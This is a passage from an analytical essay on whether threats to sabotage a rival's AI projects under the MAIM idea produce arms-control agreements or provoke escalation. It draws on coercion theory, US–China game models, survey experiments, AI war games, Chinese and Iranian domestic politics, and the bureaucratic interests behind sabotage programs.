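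Coercers often punish a target for several things at once, so the target may doubt that conceding on one will end the punishment. South African leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they believed sanctions would continue until they also abandoned apartheid. China could reasonably have the same worry about AI. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and might keep doing so for commercial or military reasons after a deal.

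The target may also fear someone other than the state it is bargaining with. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 after Israel had decided against bombing it and American legislation had limited Congress's role in lifting sanctions. Under MAIM, several states might be able to sabotage the same project, so a promise from Washington would reassure Beijing less if another government could still attack.

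Making a concession can itself be dangerous, because it may reveal something that makes the coercer demand more. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings in the 1990s show Iraq trying never to admit more about its weapons programs than it thought its enemies already knew. This is a problem for using threats to obtain inspections. A state that opened its AI laboratories might reveal that it was further ahead than anyone had realized, and invite the attack it was trying to prevent.

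To address these problems, Pauly proposes that a coercer tie each punishment to a single demand, restrain allies and domestic factions that want to punish the target regardless, and show the target how much it already knows. In 2003, the United States and Britain privately showed Libya intelligence on its nuclear purchases before Muammar Qaddafi gave up the program. Doing the same for AI would mean revealing to a rival some of what spies had learned about its project, which intelligence agencies might resist.

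Pauly reads two 20th-century crises in the same way. In the Cuban missile crisis, he credits Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba more than the secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Soviet archives show that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's terms before he knew of the missile trade, though Pauly acknowledges that most scholars see the crisis differently. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, then answered Japanese concessions with further conditions. Japan's leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the embargo, and chose war. Pauly grants that coercion theory cannot fully explain the decision of such a militaristic government.

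Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that the credibility of a coercer's promise depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. The United States has a poor recent record with Iran, having abandoned the 2015 agreement after three years. With AI, a country's growing power could make its promises harder to believe, as Delaney feared would happen if America gained a decisive advantage. Limits that bound both sides equally would reduce this problem, provided each could check the other's compliance.

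### What the game models add

Two RAND studies model the race as a game between the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma played once. The two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival no matter what the rival does, so both choose sabotage.

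Root's game supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states will drift toward attacking each other if nobody arranges something better, but it does not show that threats lead to agreements. The game is played once, so neither side can wait to see what the other does and make sabotage conditional on it. Schelling's theory is about attacks that a target can avoid, whereas Root's players carry out attacks.

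Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the possibility of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the situation less stable. Repeated play is the most surprising case, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating in a later round, much as Schelling thought the superpowers would do with nuclear tests. Repetition helps only if later rounds matter enough, and a race that one side can win outright may leave the loser no chance to respond.

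Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others, or systems that do not act as intended. But the cooperation he describes is aimed at nonproliferation, which would require much less of the two countries than halting their own projects.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race without sabotage. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. When the advantage of finishing first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend to speed up. When the risks seem greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement to go slower becomes more stable.

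Several of their assumptions make the race look less desperate than it does to MAIM's supporters. They assume that the country that finishes second still gains something, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to be at the winner's mercy. They also assume that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence, so cooperation can make the race slower and safer but can't stop it. Finally, they assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. In reality, a government that thought AI was dangerous might face one that did not, and an agreement that appealed to the first could look like a trick to the second.

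In both studies, cooperation depends on how the countries see the dangers of AI itself, and the worked example gives the same result. If racing carried a 10 percent chance of an accident that meant a loss of 100 for the state, the value of racing without any threat would fall from 30 to 20, and the state would prefer limits worth 25. It would have no need to hide its project, since secrecy would not protect it from its own accident. A rival that wanted an agreement could therefore try to convince the state that the danger was real, but the warning would be harder to believe if it came with a threat of sabotage.

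## Do threats provoke or restrain people in experiments and war games?

A warning of sabotage may frighten a rival into negotiating or anger it into refusing, and no one can tell from theory alone which effect is stronger. Past crises are a poor guide because governments tend to issue threats when relations are already bad. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads about a threat or an attack, so any sizable difference between the groups probably comes from what they read. The experiments closest to the MAIM debate concern military disputes between the United States and China. War games deal with AI directly, but they lack most of the control that experimenters have.

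### Resentment at being told what to do

People often want something more once somebody forbids it. Psychologists call this resistance to losing one's freedom of choice reactance, and the political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman argue that it is one reason coercion fails. A government reacting this way might reject limits on AI that it would have accepted without the threat, because signing would mean taking orders. This could happen even if it did not believe the threatening state was aggressive, so clearing up misunderstandings might not help much.

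Much of the research on reactance deals with health campaigns. In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) combined 35 studies with 10,658 participants. They expected commanding language to make people feel their freedom was under threat, which would produce reactance and make them less willing to follow the advice. Forceful wording did make the messages less persuasive, according to PsyPost's *forceful language makes people resist health advice*. Psychologists disagree about whether reactance is mainly anger or a tendency to think up counterarguments. The difference could matter for diplomacy, since anger may cool before talks begin, but a government that has spent months arguing for refusal would have to take back its arguments.

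However, nobody is punished for ignoring a leaflet about smoking. These studies measure resentment in people who have little to fear, while a sabotage threat would cause both resentment and fear. The studies are therefore more useful for deciding how to word a threat than whether to make one.

### A pilot's death over the East China Sea

*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment in which fear and anger compete more directly. In February 2016, 1,761 Americans recruited online read a short account of a dispute in which the United States claimed the right to conduct military operations in the East China Sea and China wanted to restrict American access. One group read only this. Another also read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane that was "trespassing," killing the pilot.

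The attack raised support for using force from 40 to 64 percent. If people simply weighed costs, it should have made them more cautious, because it showed that standing firm could be deadly. Telling respondents that American forces in the region were superior to China's, rather than inferior, had only about a sixth to a tenth as much effect.

The attack could have changed people's minds by revealing something about China, as Kydd's model of the spiral would predict, and respondents who read about it did judge China's military intentions to be more aggressive. To separate this from other causes, Dafoe and his coauthors told two more groups about a Chinese jet that made several dangerous passes close to an American plane. The planes narrowly missed each other in one version and collided on the third pass in the other, killing the American pilot. Because luck seemed to decide the outcome, the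 collision revealed little extra about China, and the two groups judged its intentions similarly. Yet the group that read about the collision was more willing to use force.

| What respondents would accept to uphold the American claim | Attack, compared with no incident | Collision, compared with a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Using military force | 64 percent, up from 40 | 58 percent, up from 46 |
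| Some economic cost | 66 percent, up from 57 | 66 percent, up from 58 |
| At least a low risk of war | 58 percent, up from 42 | Small rise, possibly due to chance |
| Some military deaths | 38 percent, up from 27 | Small rise, possibly due to chance |

A fifth group read that an American pilot had crashed in a storm during a routine exercise. This group was no more determined than the one that read of no incident, so loss alone was not the reason either. Dafoe and colleagues think honor and reputation explain the results best. After reading of the attack or the collision, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honoring the dead pilot, and less to the danger of war.

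Respondents became more hostile after the collision without concluding that China was more aggressive than they had thought. This is a problem for the idea that a threat does little damage if the rival understands it as defensive. A government might accept that its rival attacked a data center out of fear and still feel that it had to hit back.

But the experiment mostly tests reactions to harm, and a threat comes before any harm. Its closest case to a warning is the near miss, in which the Chinese jet endangered an American without hurting him. Support for force was 46 percent in that group, compared with 40 percent among people who read of no incident. With roughly 350 people in each group, chance could easily produce a six-point gap. So although the study is strong evidence that killing someone provokes the other side, it is weak evidence about the effect of a warning.

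Dafoe and his coauthors also reviewed historical incidents. The most provocative tended to be deadly, public and intentional, and to come without an apology. By that standard, a missile strike on a staffed data center would be among the most provocative forms of sabotage, and a covert disruption that hurt nobody would be among the least. Threats can cause outrage too. When French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats in the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, Americans answered with the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute." Leaders sometimes resist such anger, as Kennedy did when Soviet forces shot down an American plane during the Cuban missile crisis and his commanders wanted to strike back.

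A threat may even be more convincing because it provokes. Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, built a mathematical model in which threatening a rival makes it more determined to resist. A bluffing state has good reason to avoid this, so a state that accepts the risk looks more serious. If the same is true of AI, a public American warning could leave Beijing both angrier and more certain that Washington meant it. Whether Beijing then gave way would depend on which effect was stronger.

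### Threats that come with a believable promise

MAIM's supporters can point to a survey experiment that produced concessions. Cebul and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to imagine that China was making demands of the United States. The experiment varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint after other countries complied with its demands. Respondents were more willing to give in when they believed China would both punish the United States for refusing and leave it alone for complying.

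Greater Chinese power made the threats more believable and the promises less believable. A record of restraint made the promises more believable. The United States has had no chance to build such a record with AI, because it has never threatened a rival's project and then held back when the rival complied.

Every participant in this study faced a coercive China, so the study can show what makes a threat succeed but not whether the United States would have been more cooperative without a threat. Giving way once in an imaginary dispute is also much easier than admitting inspectors for years. Within those limits, the experiment supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that pressure can lead to compliance.

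### Seeing the dispute from the other side

Jervis traced spirals partly to failures of empathy. If he was right, governments might be able to make threats more safely by first considering how the rival would interpret them. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested the effect of empathy with matching survey experiments in China and the United States. Respondents in both countries reasoned as the security dilemma predicts, especially those in China. Prompting people to consider the other side's point of view changed the policies they preferred, but it often made them favor escalation.

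This is plausible because the effect of such a prompt depends on what people already believe about the rival. Someone who thinks the rival is hostile will imagine it making hostile plans. An American official who tried to picture China's reaction to a sabotage threat might decide that China was about to strike, and recommend striking first.

However, this finding is uncertain. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyzes survey and experimental data from the two countries, finds that perspective taking reduces support for escalation, but that only a limited part of the reduction came from changes in how people saw the security dilemma. Nationalism more consistently influenced people, making them more hawkish, especially when they attributed hostile motives to the other side. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also discusses the risks of relying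 on empathy to correct misperceptions.

Other attempts to calm people have done no better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about factors that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma, such as trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and being able to tell defensive arms from offensive ones. They also pointed out that each side's fears feed the other's. None of these prompts readily reduced the sense of threat.

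Such persistent suspicion is a problem for both camps in the MAIM debate. It leaves less trust for a sabotage threat to destroy, but it is also a reason against relying on the mutual pledges that Mazarr suggests. But the prompts were only text on a screen, and a gesture that requires real sacrifice, of the kind Kydd described, might reduce suspicion more.

### Would leaders react the same way?

Survey respondents do not command cyber forces or negotiate treaties, and a president with good intelligence and experienced advisers might be harder to provoke. Kertzer (2022) examined this objection in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* by comparing 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and ordinary people. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the gaps in their political attitudes come from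 the elites' backgrounds and other personal characteristics rather than from their expertise.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran one of the few experiments on how politicians read threats, using members of Israel's parliament (*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, 2018). Signals that were costly to send or made it harder to back down affected how determined a country looked, both to the legislators and to the public. The legislators differed a good deal in how credible they found these signals, depending more on their outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. Two officials in Beijing could therefore read the same warning about AI differently, and its effect might depend on which of them the leader listened to.

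Governments also make many of these decisions in groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to several errors that make conflict more likely. These errors include undervaluing an offer because a rival made it and assuming that harm was intentional. The first could ruin a proposal for AI inspections, and the second could lead a government to suspect an attack when a data center fails for ordinary reasons.

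Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, found that groups initially saw an adversary as more determined than individuals did, then changed their minds less in response to new information. A committee may therefore revise its views less after a threat than belief-updating calculations suggest. That would limit the damage a threat does to trust, but it would also make later assurances less effective.

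Time pressure is another worry, because MAIM may require governments to act within weeks of discovering a dangerous project. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition leads people to favor retaliation and accept the deterrence model, while careful thought leads them toward diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment that put respondents under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War texts by American officials, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. If they are right, sabotage threats are least likely to produce an agreement during a sudden AI breakthrough, which is when MAIM's supporters think such threats are most necessary.

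Survey respondents also risk nothing by choosing war. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) repeated a range of survey experiments and found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical substantially changed the results, but it could not test decisions in which a wrong answer would kill people. It also found that adding detail weakened the effects. A real AI crisis would come with far more information than a one-page story, so the figures from these surveys may overstate how much a single incident would matter.

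Public anger can still constrain a leader who does not share it. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) report two survey experiments and a natural comparison in China. They found that leaders who draw attention to foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. This gives some support to Schelling's suggestion that private demands are easier to satisfy.

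### What players do in AI war games

In a war game, people argue over a crisis for hours with incomplete information, sometimes against opponents who respond. This is closer to how governments make decisions than filling in a questionnaire is. But a game usually has few players and many things happening at once, and designers rarely run it repeatedly with a threat in only some randomly chosen sessions. So if talks collapse after a threat, nobody can be sure the threat was the cause.

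Language models could play often enough to allow that comparison. Panda and Reddie (2026) recount in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that researchers have already put them through simulated nuclear crises, and that the results made alarming headlines. But such results would mainly be evidence about the models, because a model that escalates may be imitating the dramatic crises in its training data, and it has no voters or cities to protect.

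*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise with human participants. In six sessions of a scenario named "Two Moonshots," they advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. They then learned that a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and wanted the government's support.

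Participants often wanted to speed up American AI by investing more and relaxing energy regulations. They also considered giving companies access to sensitive or classified data. They disagreed about how far to go. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain an important advantage favored more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. People who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity wanted to accelerate American work or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China.

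Predd and colleagues also report that participants' views on the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered steps that might destabilize relations with China. The participants' split over safety fits Root's finding that shared dangers make cooperation possible. The exercise shows which American advisers might support a sabotage threat, but it cannot show how China would respond, because the participants advised only one side. They also held their beliefs before the exercise began. Someone who expects a decisive advantage may already distrust China for other reasons, so changing that one belief might not change their advice.

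In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, players typically form four rival teams that represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers report that governments which think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. They say this is a growing concern. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI in these games without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

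These results support the MAIM paper's forecast that a government might attack rather than lose the race. The developers also found that companies often emphasized safety when talking to governments but gave it less priority internally. Any limits that relied on companies' own reports would be vulnerable to the same behavior, whether or not a threat had helped bring them about.

The effect of a threat also depends on how much the threatening side can offer. In one tabletop game, an American government deeply worried about AI led other countries into a pause, and humanity kept control. In another, a worried China could not get a pause because it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and unwilling to stop, and because countries such as Brazil were too afraid of Washington to support China's proposal. One person involved thought China should have pressed harder for a deal early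 on, since the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

In the second game, conventional missiles destroyed data centers that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, immediately became more valuable, because each month of its production was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. The games suggest that an attack meant to slow the AI race could start a contest over the factories that would replace the lost chips, but two games with different starting conditions cannot show that strikes prevent agreements.

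## Do foreign threats strengthen hardliners in the targeted state?

Game models of the AI race usually treat the targeted state as a single player, but officials within a government disagree. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found that top decision-makers disagreed in half of the international crises they studied. A sabotage threat can therefore help one side of an argument within the Chinese government, as well as affect what Beijing believes about Washington.

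### A leader at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared international negotiation to a game played at two tables. A leader faces foreign governments at one table and, at the other, domestic legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers, who can block a deal or remove the leader. Putnam called the agreements that would win enough support at home the "win-set." Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

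Governments may need to win support for an agreement even when no vote is required. In 1930, Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. In China, the people whose consent matters might include senior Party figures, security officials and the companies that would have to open their data centers.

Suppose a Chinese leader is willing to let foreign inspectors into large data centers and can persuade just enough colleagues to agree. Washington then threatens to sabotage Chinese AI unless he admits the inspectors. The terms haven't changed, but some of his colleagues now regard accepting them as surrender, so he no longer has enough support for the deal.

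Foreign pressure can also weaken hardliners. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, as the United States had been urging. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public, but he privately favored the policy and "let himself be pushed." Japan made a similar promise, and an official at its finance ministry, which had resisted, attributed the decision 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics. In each country, a faction that already wanted the policy used the foreign demand to defeat its opponents.

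Putnam called the effect of foreign pressure on domestic politics "reverberation." He thought it helped agreements more often than it hurt them, partly because governments avoid public pressure when they expect it to backfire. But he also thought a backlash was more likely when people saw the country applying the pressure as an adversary, and that foreign persuasion worked less often on military matters than on economic ones. Both problems apply to a sabotage threat. China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) surveyed 2,506 Chinese people between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 73 percent saw the United States as a threat to China's security. But respondents also counted technological innovation among the areas where the two countries had most in common, so there may be some public support for a deal of some kind.

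A leader may sign an agreement that people at home then refuse to carry out. Putnam called this "involuntary defection" and distinguished it from deliberate cheating. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. If a Chinese security agency kept a banned project going against the wishes of China's leader, American intelligence might mistake this for deliberate cheating and recommend an attack.

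People who say that threats "strengthen hardliners" may mean that the public rallies behind its leaders, that power shifts from one faction to another even if nobody's opinion changes, or that moderates conclude the hardliners were right. Rallying is not always bad for diplomacy. Putnam thought a popular leader could make more concessions over the objections of critics at home. It is more serious when moderates change their minds, because that leaves fewer people in any faction who want an agreement.

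### Does the public rally?

Vladimir Putin's approval ratings stayed very high after the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in 2014, and many observers thought the sanctions were helping him. Frye (2017), in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?*, tested this with two national surveys. In November 2016, he asked 2,000 Russians to rate their support for their leadership from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 among people who heard nothing about sanctions, 3.40 among those reminded of American sanctions, and 3.46 among those reminded of European ones. In January 2017, with 1,600 respondents, the average was 3.71 among those reminded of American sanctions and 3.59 among those who were not, a difference that could easily be chance.

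Support did rise, to 3.95, when interviewers added that the sanctions were a response to Russia's annexation of Crimea. Frye concluded that Russians were rallying behind the annexation, which was very popular, rather than against the sanctions. A threat to sabotage an AI project could set off the same kind of rally if the public is proud of the project, because whoever makes the threat has to name the project.

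Frye's surveys have an important limitation because they reminded respondents of sanctions that were more than two years old. Most respondents probably knew about them already, and a reminder is much weaker than news of a fresh threat. The sanctions also targeted particular firms and individuals, so most Russians felt them only indirectly. Even so, the reminder lowered Russians' rating of the United States from 2.10 to 1.92. That hostility seemed reversible, because Russians who heard that Donald Trump would probably weaken the sanctions rated the United States more highly than those who heard nothing.

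Two major foreign disputes did little to rally support for China's political system. Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, compared surveys taken before and after the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands and the 2018–19 trade war with the United States began. Anti-foreign feeling rose moderately, but general support for the political system did not change. In the United States, information about a threat from China did not reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans in an experiment reported in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*

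### Do people take a harder line?

People can want their government to refuse concessions even if they think no better of it. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) found that the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods made in the West Bank, a fairly mild measure, increased Israelis' hostility toward Europe and their support for hardline policies. A survey experiment in the same paper varied the type of sanction and who imposed it, and found that Israelis were likely to favor concessions only if a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott.

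The Russian and Israeli results can both be right, because Frye asked about support for leaders and Grossman and colleagues asked about support for policies. Support for policies matters more for negotiated limits. The Israeli study also suggests that even heavy pressure works poorly unless it comes from a friendly country, and the United States is not friendly with China.

In *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020) surveyed Chinese internet users about American threats to punish China over its currency policy. They compared three explanations for why such pressure backfires: the threats might change people's material interests, stir up their national identity, or teach them something about the policy. The evidence favored the third explanation. The threats could reduce support for changing the policy because they altered people's views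 about who would gain and lose.

A Chinese official with no strong feelings about America could reason the same way about AI. If Washington is willing to threaten sabotage to get inspections, the official might infer that inspections mainly benefit Washington. Terms that visibly bound American companies too might remove that suspicion, but calmer language would not.

The closest Chinese evidence on military threats comes from *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017). Its 2015 survey experiment described an imaginary crisis with Japan and compared approval of a Chinese leader who made a concession in different ways. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader accepted United Nations mediation, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the harm conflict would do to China's development, or promised economic sanctions instead of force. It fell below the baseline only when the leader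 backed down in response to American military threats.

Beijing has some room to look tough without closing off talks. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened to use force, but approved of vague threats that it never carried out. If Beijing wanted to keep negotiating, it could therefore answer an American warning with angry but vague language, since a precise counterthreat would leave it less free to back down.

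Other evidence suggests that pressure softens opinion once it causes economic harm. During the trade war, Yue surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese people in two waves, asking them to judge different outcomes of the dispute. In August 2018, economic losses had at most a fifth as much influence on their approval as China's reputation for standing firm. By January 2019, after the tariffs had escalated, losses had about half as much influence, and among people with a more favorable view of the United States the two had about equal influence. Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues found in *Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions* that Russians who reported economic hardship were more likely to favor peace negotiations over Ukraine, though those who already disliked the war may have been more willing to report hardship.

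Tariffs hurt a little more each month, which gives people time to reconsider. A sabotage threat does not harm the public until someone carries it out, so it may cause the early defiance that Yue observed but not the later fatigue.

### Which coalition is in power?

Factional politics matters more than public opinion if a small group makes the decision. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Solingen (1994) examined countries in the Middle East, South Asia, Latin America and on the Korean Peninsula that had neither renounced nuclear weapons nor openly committed to them. She argued that coalitions pursuing economic liberalization were more likely to join regional nuclear agreements than inward-looking coalitions of nationalists or religious radicals.

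Her explanation, which she restates in *Author's Response*, is that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment have a lot to lose from building a bomb, while leaders who rely on self-sufficiency, state and military industry, and nationalism have less. If she is right, foreign pressure that cuts a country off from the world economy can do lasting damage, because it removes the reward that the outward-looking coalition offers its supporters.

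Nuclear programs are an imperfect comparison for AI because nuclear weapons bring a trading nation no income, while AI could increase economic growth. China's most outward-looking companies and officials may therefore want advanced AI as much as its nationalists do. These companies and officials might still accept limits on the most dangerous research in return for access to foreign chips and customers, but they would have little reason to argue for that bargain if a sabotage threat were combined with tighter export controls.

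### Iran, November 2020 to April 2021

In Iran, attacks on the nuclear program overlapped with a negotiation and an argument between factions. Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. President Hassan Rouhani hoped to revive the deal with Joe Biden, who won the American election in November 2020. Conservatives who disliked the deal controlled Iran's parliament.

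On November 27, 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian nuclear scientist and deputy defense minister, and Iran blamed Israel. Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020) reports that two days later, 232 of the 246 lawmakers present voted to fast-track a bill expanding the nuclear program. The bill was law by December 2.

Parliament had taken up the bill in early November, before the killing, although that sequence makes it look as though the killing produced the law. According to Iran News' *Gearing up for ‘strategic’ measure to counter sanctions*, 196 of the 217 lawmakers present voted to treat the earlier draft as urgent. That was 90 percent, compared with 94 percent after the killing. The table compares that draft, as Iran News summarized it, with the final text in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*. Centrifuges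 are machines that enrich uranium, and the Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives international inspectors wider access.

| Measure | Draft before the killing | Law of December 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent | At least 120 kg a year, within two months | At least 120 kg a year, starting immediately |
| Uranium enriched above 20 percent | Not mentioned | Meet the country's peaceful needs |
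| IR-2m centrifuges | At least 1,000 within three months | The same |
| IR-6 centrifuges | 164, rising to 1,000 by March 2021 | 164 within three months, 1,000 within a year |
| Uranium metal plant | Not mentioned | Open within five months |
| Additional Protocol | Stop after three months without relief on banking and oil sales | Stop after two months without such relief |
| Officials who refuse to comply | Not mentioned | Criminal penalties |

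Most of the law therefore predated the killing, and one deadline became looser afterward. The hardliners already had a text and a large majority, both partly because of American sanctions. Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program* explains that parliament should have considered the November bill within two weeks, but it was still pending about three weeks later, when Fakhrizadeh died. His death let the hardliners move it to a faster track. Without the killing, some version would probably have passed, but Rouhani might have been able to delay it until Biden took office.

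The killing also gave hardliners an argument against the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran International's *Iran Parliament Passes Bill to Escalate Nuclear Standoff* reports that lawmakers blamed the deal for the assassination, while Rouhani urged them not to "take the bait." Press TV's *Rouhani says his admin. opposed to Majlis emergency bill on sanctions* (2020) reports that he still opposed the bill as harmful to diplomacy on the day it became law. Officials who refused to carry out the law risked prosecution.

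Hardliners in one country can also help those in another. NIAC's *Iran Moves Forward with Nuclear Expansion* reports a warning from Diako Hosseini, an analyst at the Rouhani government's own research center, that the bill could strengthen people around Biden who opposed returning to the deal. But the lawmaker Mohammad Nabavian suggested that Iran could use the bill to win early sanctions relief. This fits Putnam's observation that a leader whose domestic politics leave little room for concessions can demand more abroad. Foreign governments therefore have to be wary of taking such constraints at face value.

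Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and restricted inspections in February. Rouhani's government softened the restrictions through a temporary arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that preserved some monitoring. Indirect talks with the United States opened in Vienna on April 6.

On April 11, sabotage cut the power at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and damaged centrifuges. Iran again blamed Israel, and two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It started within the week. The link between attack and escalation is much stronger here than in December, because the announcement followed so quickly and the December law had not specified 60 percent, although its clause on enrichment above 20 percent left room for it.

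After the sabotage, diplomats met again in Vienna on April 15 and continued through six rounds until June 20. But Iran's nuclear program was now larger and more advanced, so Iran would have had to give up more to return to the old limits than it would have in early April. The deal was never restored, though disputes over sanctions and over guarantees against another American withdrawal would have made agreement difficult even without the sabotage.

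Both events were attacks, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of warnings. Iran also blamed Israel for them, but it was negotiating with the United States. If Washington had made a threat, Iran might have known better what it had to do to avoid harm, but Rouhani might also have found it harder to keep his diplomats in Vienna.

### When a hardliner can make the deal

Even if threats bring hardliners to power, an agreement may still be possible. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anticommunist, opened relations with China in 1972, when a more conciliatory president might have faced accusations of weakness. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 2005 that voters suspect a dove will seek peace even when it is unwise, so they find a hawk's judgment that the risk is worth taking more convincing. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found in a series of survey experiments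 that hawks face less domestic resistance than doves when they begin a reconciliation.

The advantage applies only if the hawk wants a deal. Putnam noted that a leader who is more hardline than the public can just as easily use popularity to resist a deal. A threat might persuade some hawks that an AI race is too dangerous, but those who see AI as a route to national survival may decide to build faster.

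Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that hawks who make peaceful gestures may face problems with the rival that offset their advantage at home. The rival may reasonably wonder whether a leader with a long record of hostility is offering inspections in good faith.

Finally, making an overture is different from yielding to a threat. In Quek and Johnston's experiment, nationalists and hawks reacted especially badly to a Chinese leader who backed down under American military pressure. A hardline leader relies on these people to defend a compromise. A hawkish leader in Beijing could more easily justify limits on AI as China's own initiative, or as the result of United Nations mediation, than as a concession made to avoid sabotage.

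The election of Ebrahim Raisi, a conservative, as Iran's president in June 2021 tested part of this argument. With conservatives running both the government and parliament, Raisi had less to fear from hardliners than his predecessor, Hassan Rouhani. His government returned to the Vienna talks that November but never agreed on terms with Washington.

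## Do agencies and companies acquire a stake in the threat?

A new president can replace a hardline cabinet within weeks, but the offices that prepare for sabotage remain. A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects needs people to find weak points in those projects, keep their findings secret and stay ready to act for years. Those people need budgets, security clearances and contractors. An agreement would end much of their work, so they might oppose one even after the danger that prompted the threat had passed. The threat could then block an agreement without making the rival any more hostile, because the opposition would come from within the threatening state.

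### How a fear becomes a program

Wrecking another country's data centers in peacetime would normally look like aggression. To make it acceptable, someone has to persuade others that survival is at stake. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this securitization. In their definition, quoted in the review article *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a speaker uses "a rhetoric of existential threat" to take an issue out of normal politics. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts it. A securitized danger can still be real. *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter published by E-International Relations, points out that scholars who study the securitization of the Islamic State do not doubt that the group carried out attacks.

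MAIM's supporters make this kind of argument when they describe sabotage as self-defense against a project that could end a state's independence. It is harder to tell whether they have convinced anyone, because the theory has no clear test of acceptance, according to its critics. One proposal distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair, for example, had Parliament's consent but not the public's support when he took Britain into the Iraq war in 2003. The formal mandate probably matters more for a policy of threats, since money and legal powers can outlast public alarm.

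Intelligence services and armed forces also help define threats, and they compete over whose assessment is right. Much of the evidence about a rival's AI would be secret. If the agency that held this evidence also ran the sabotage program, few outsiders could challenge its view that the program was still necessary.

In *Myths of Empire*, the political scientist Jack Snyder explains how such interests can combine. Groups that want colonies, military spending or protection from foreign trade support one another's programs, a practice known as logrolling. They then justify the package as necessary for national survival. Often they come to believe this themselves, which makes the policy hard to correct.

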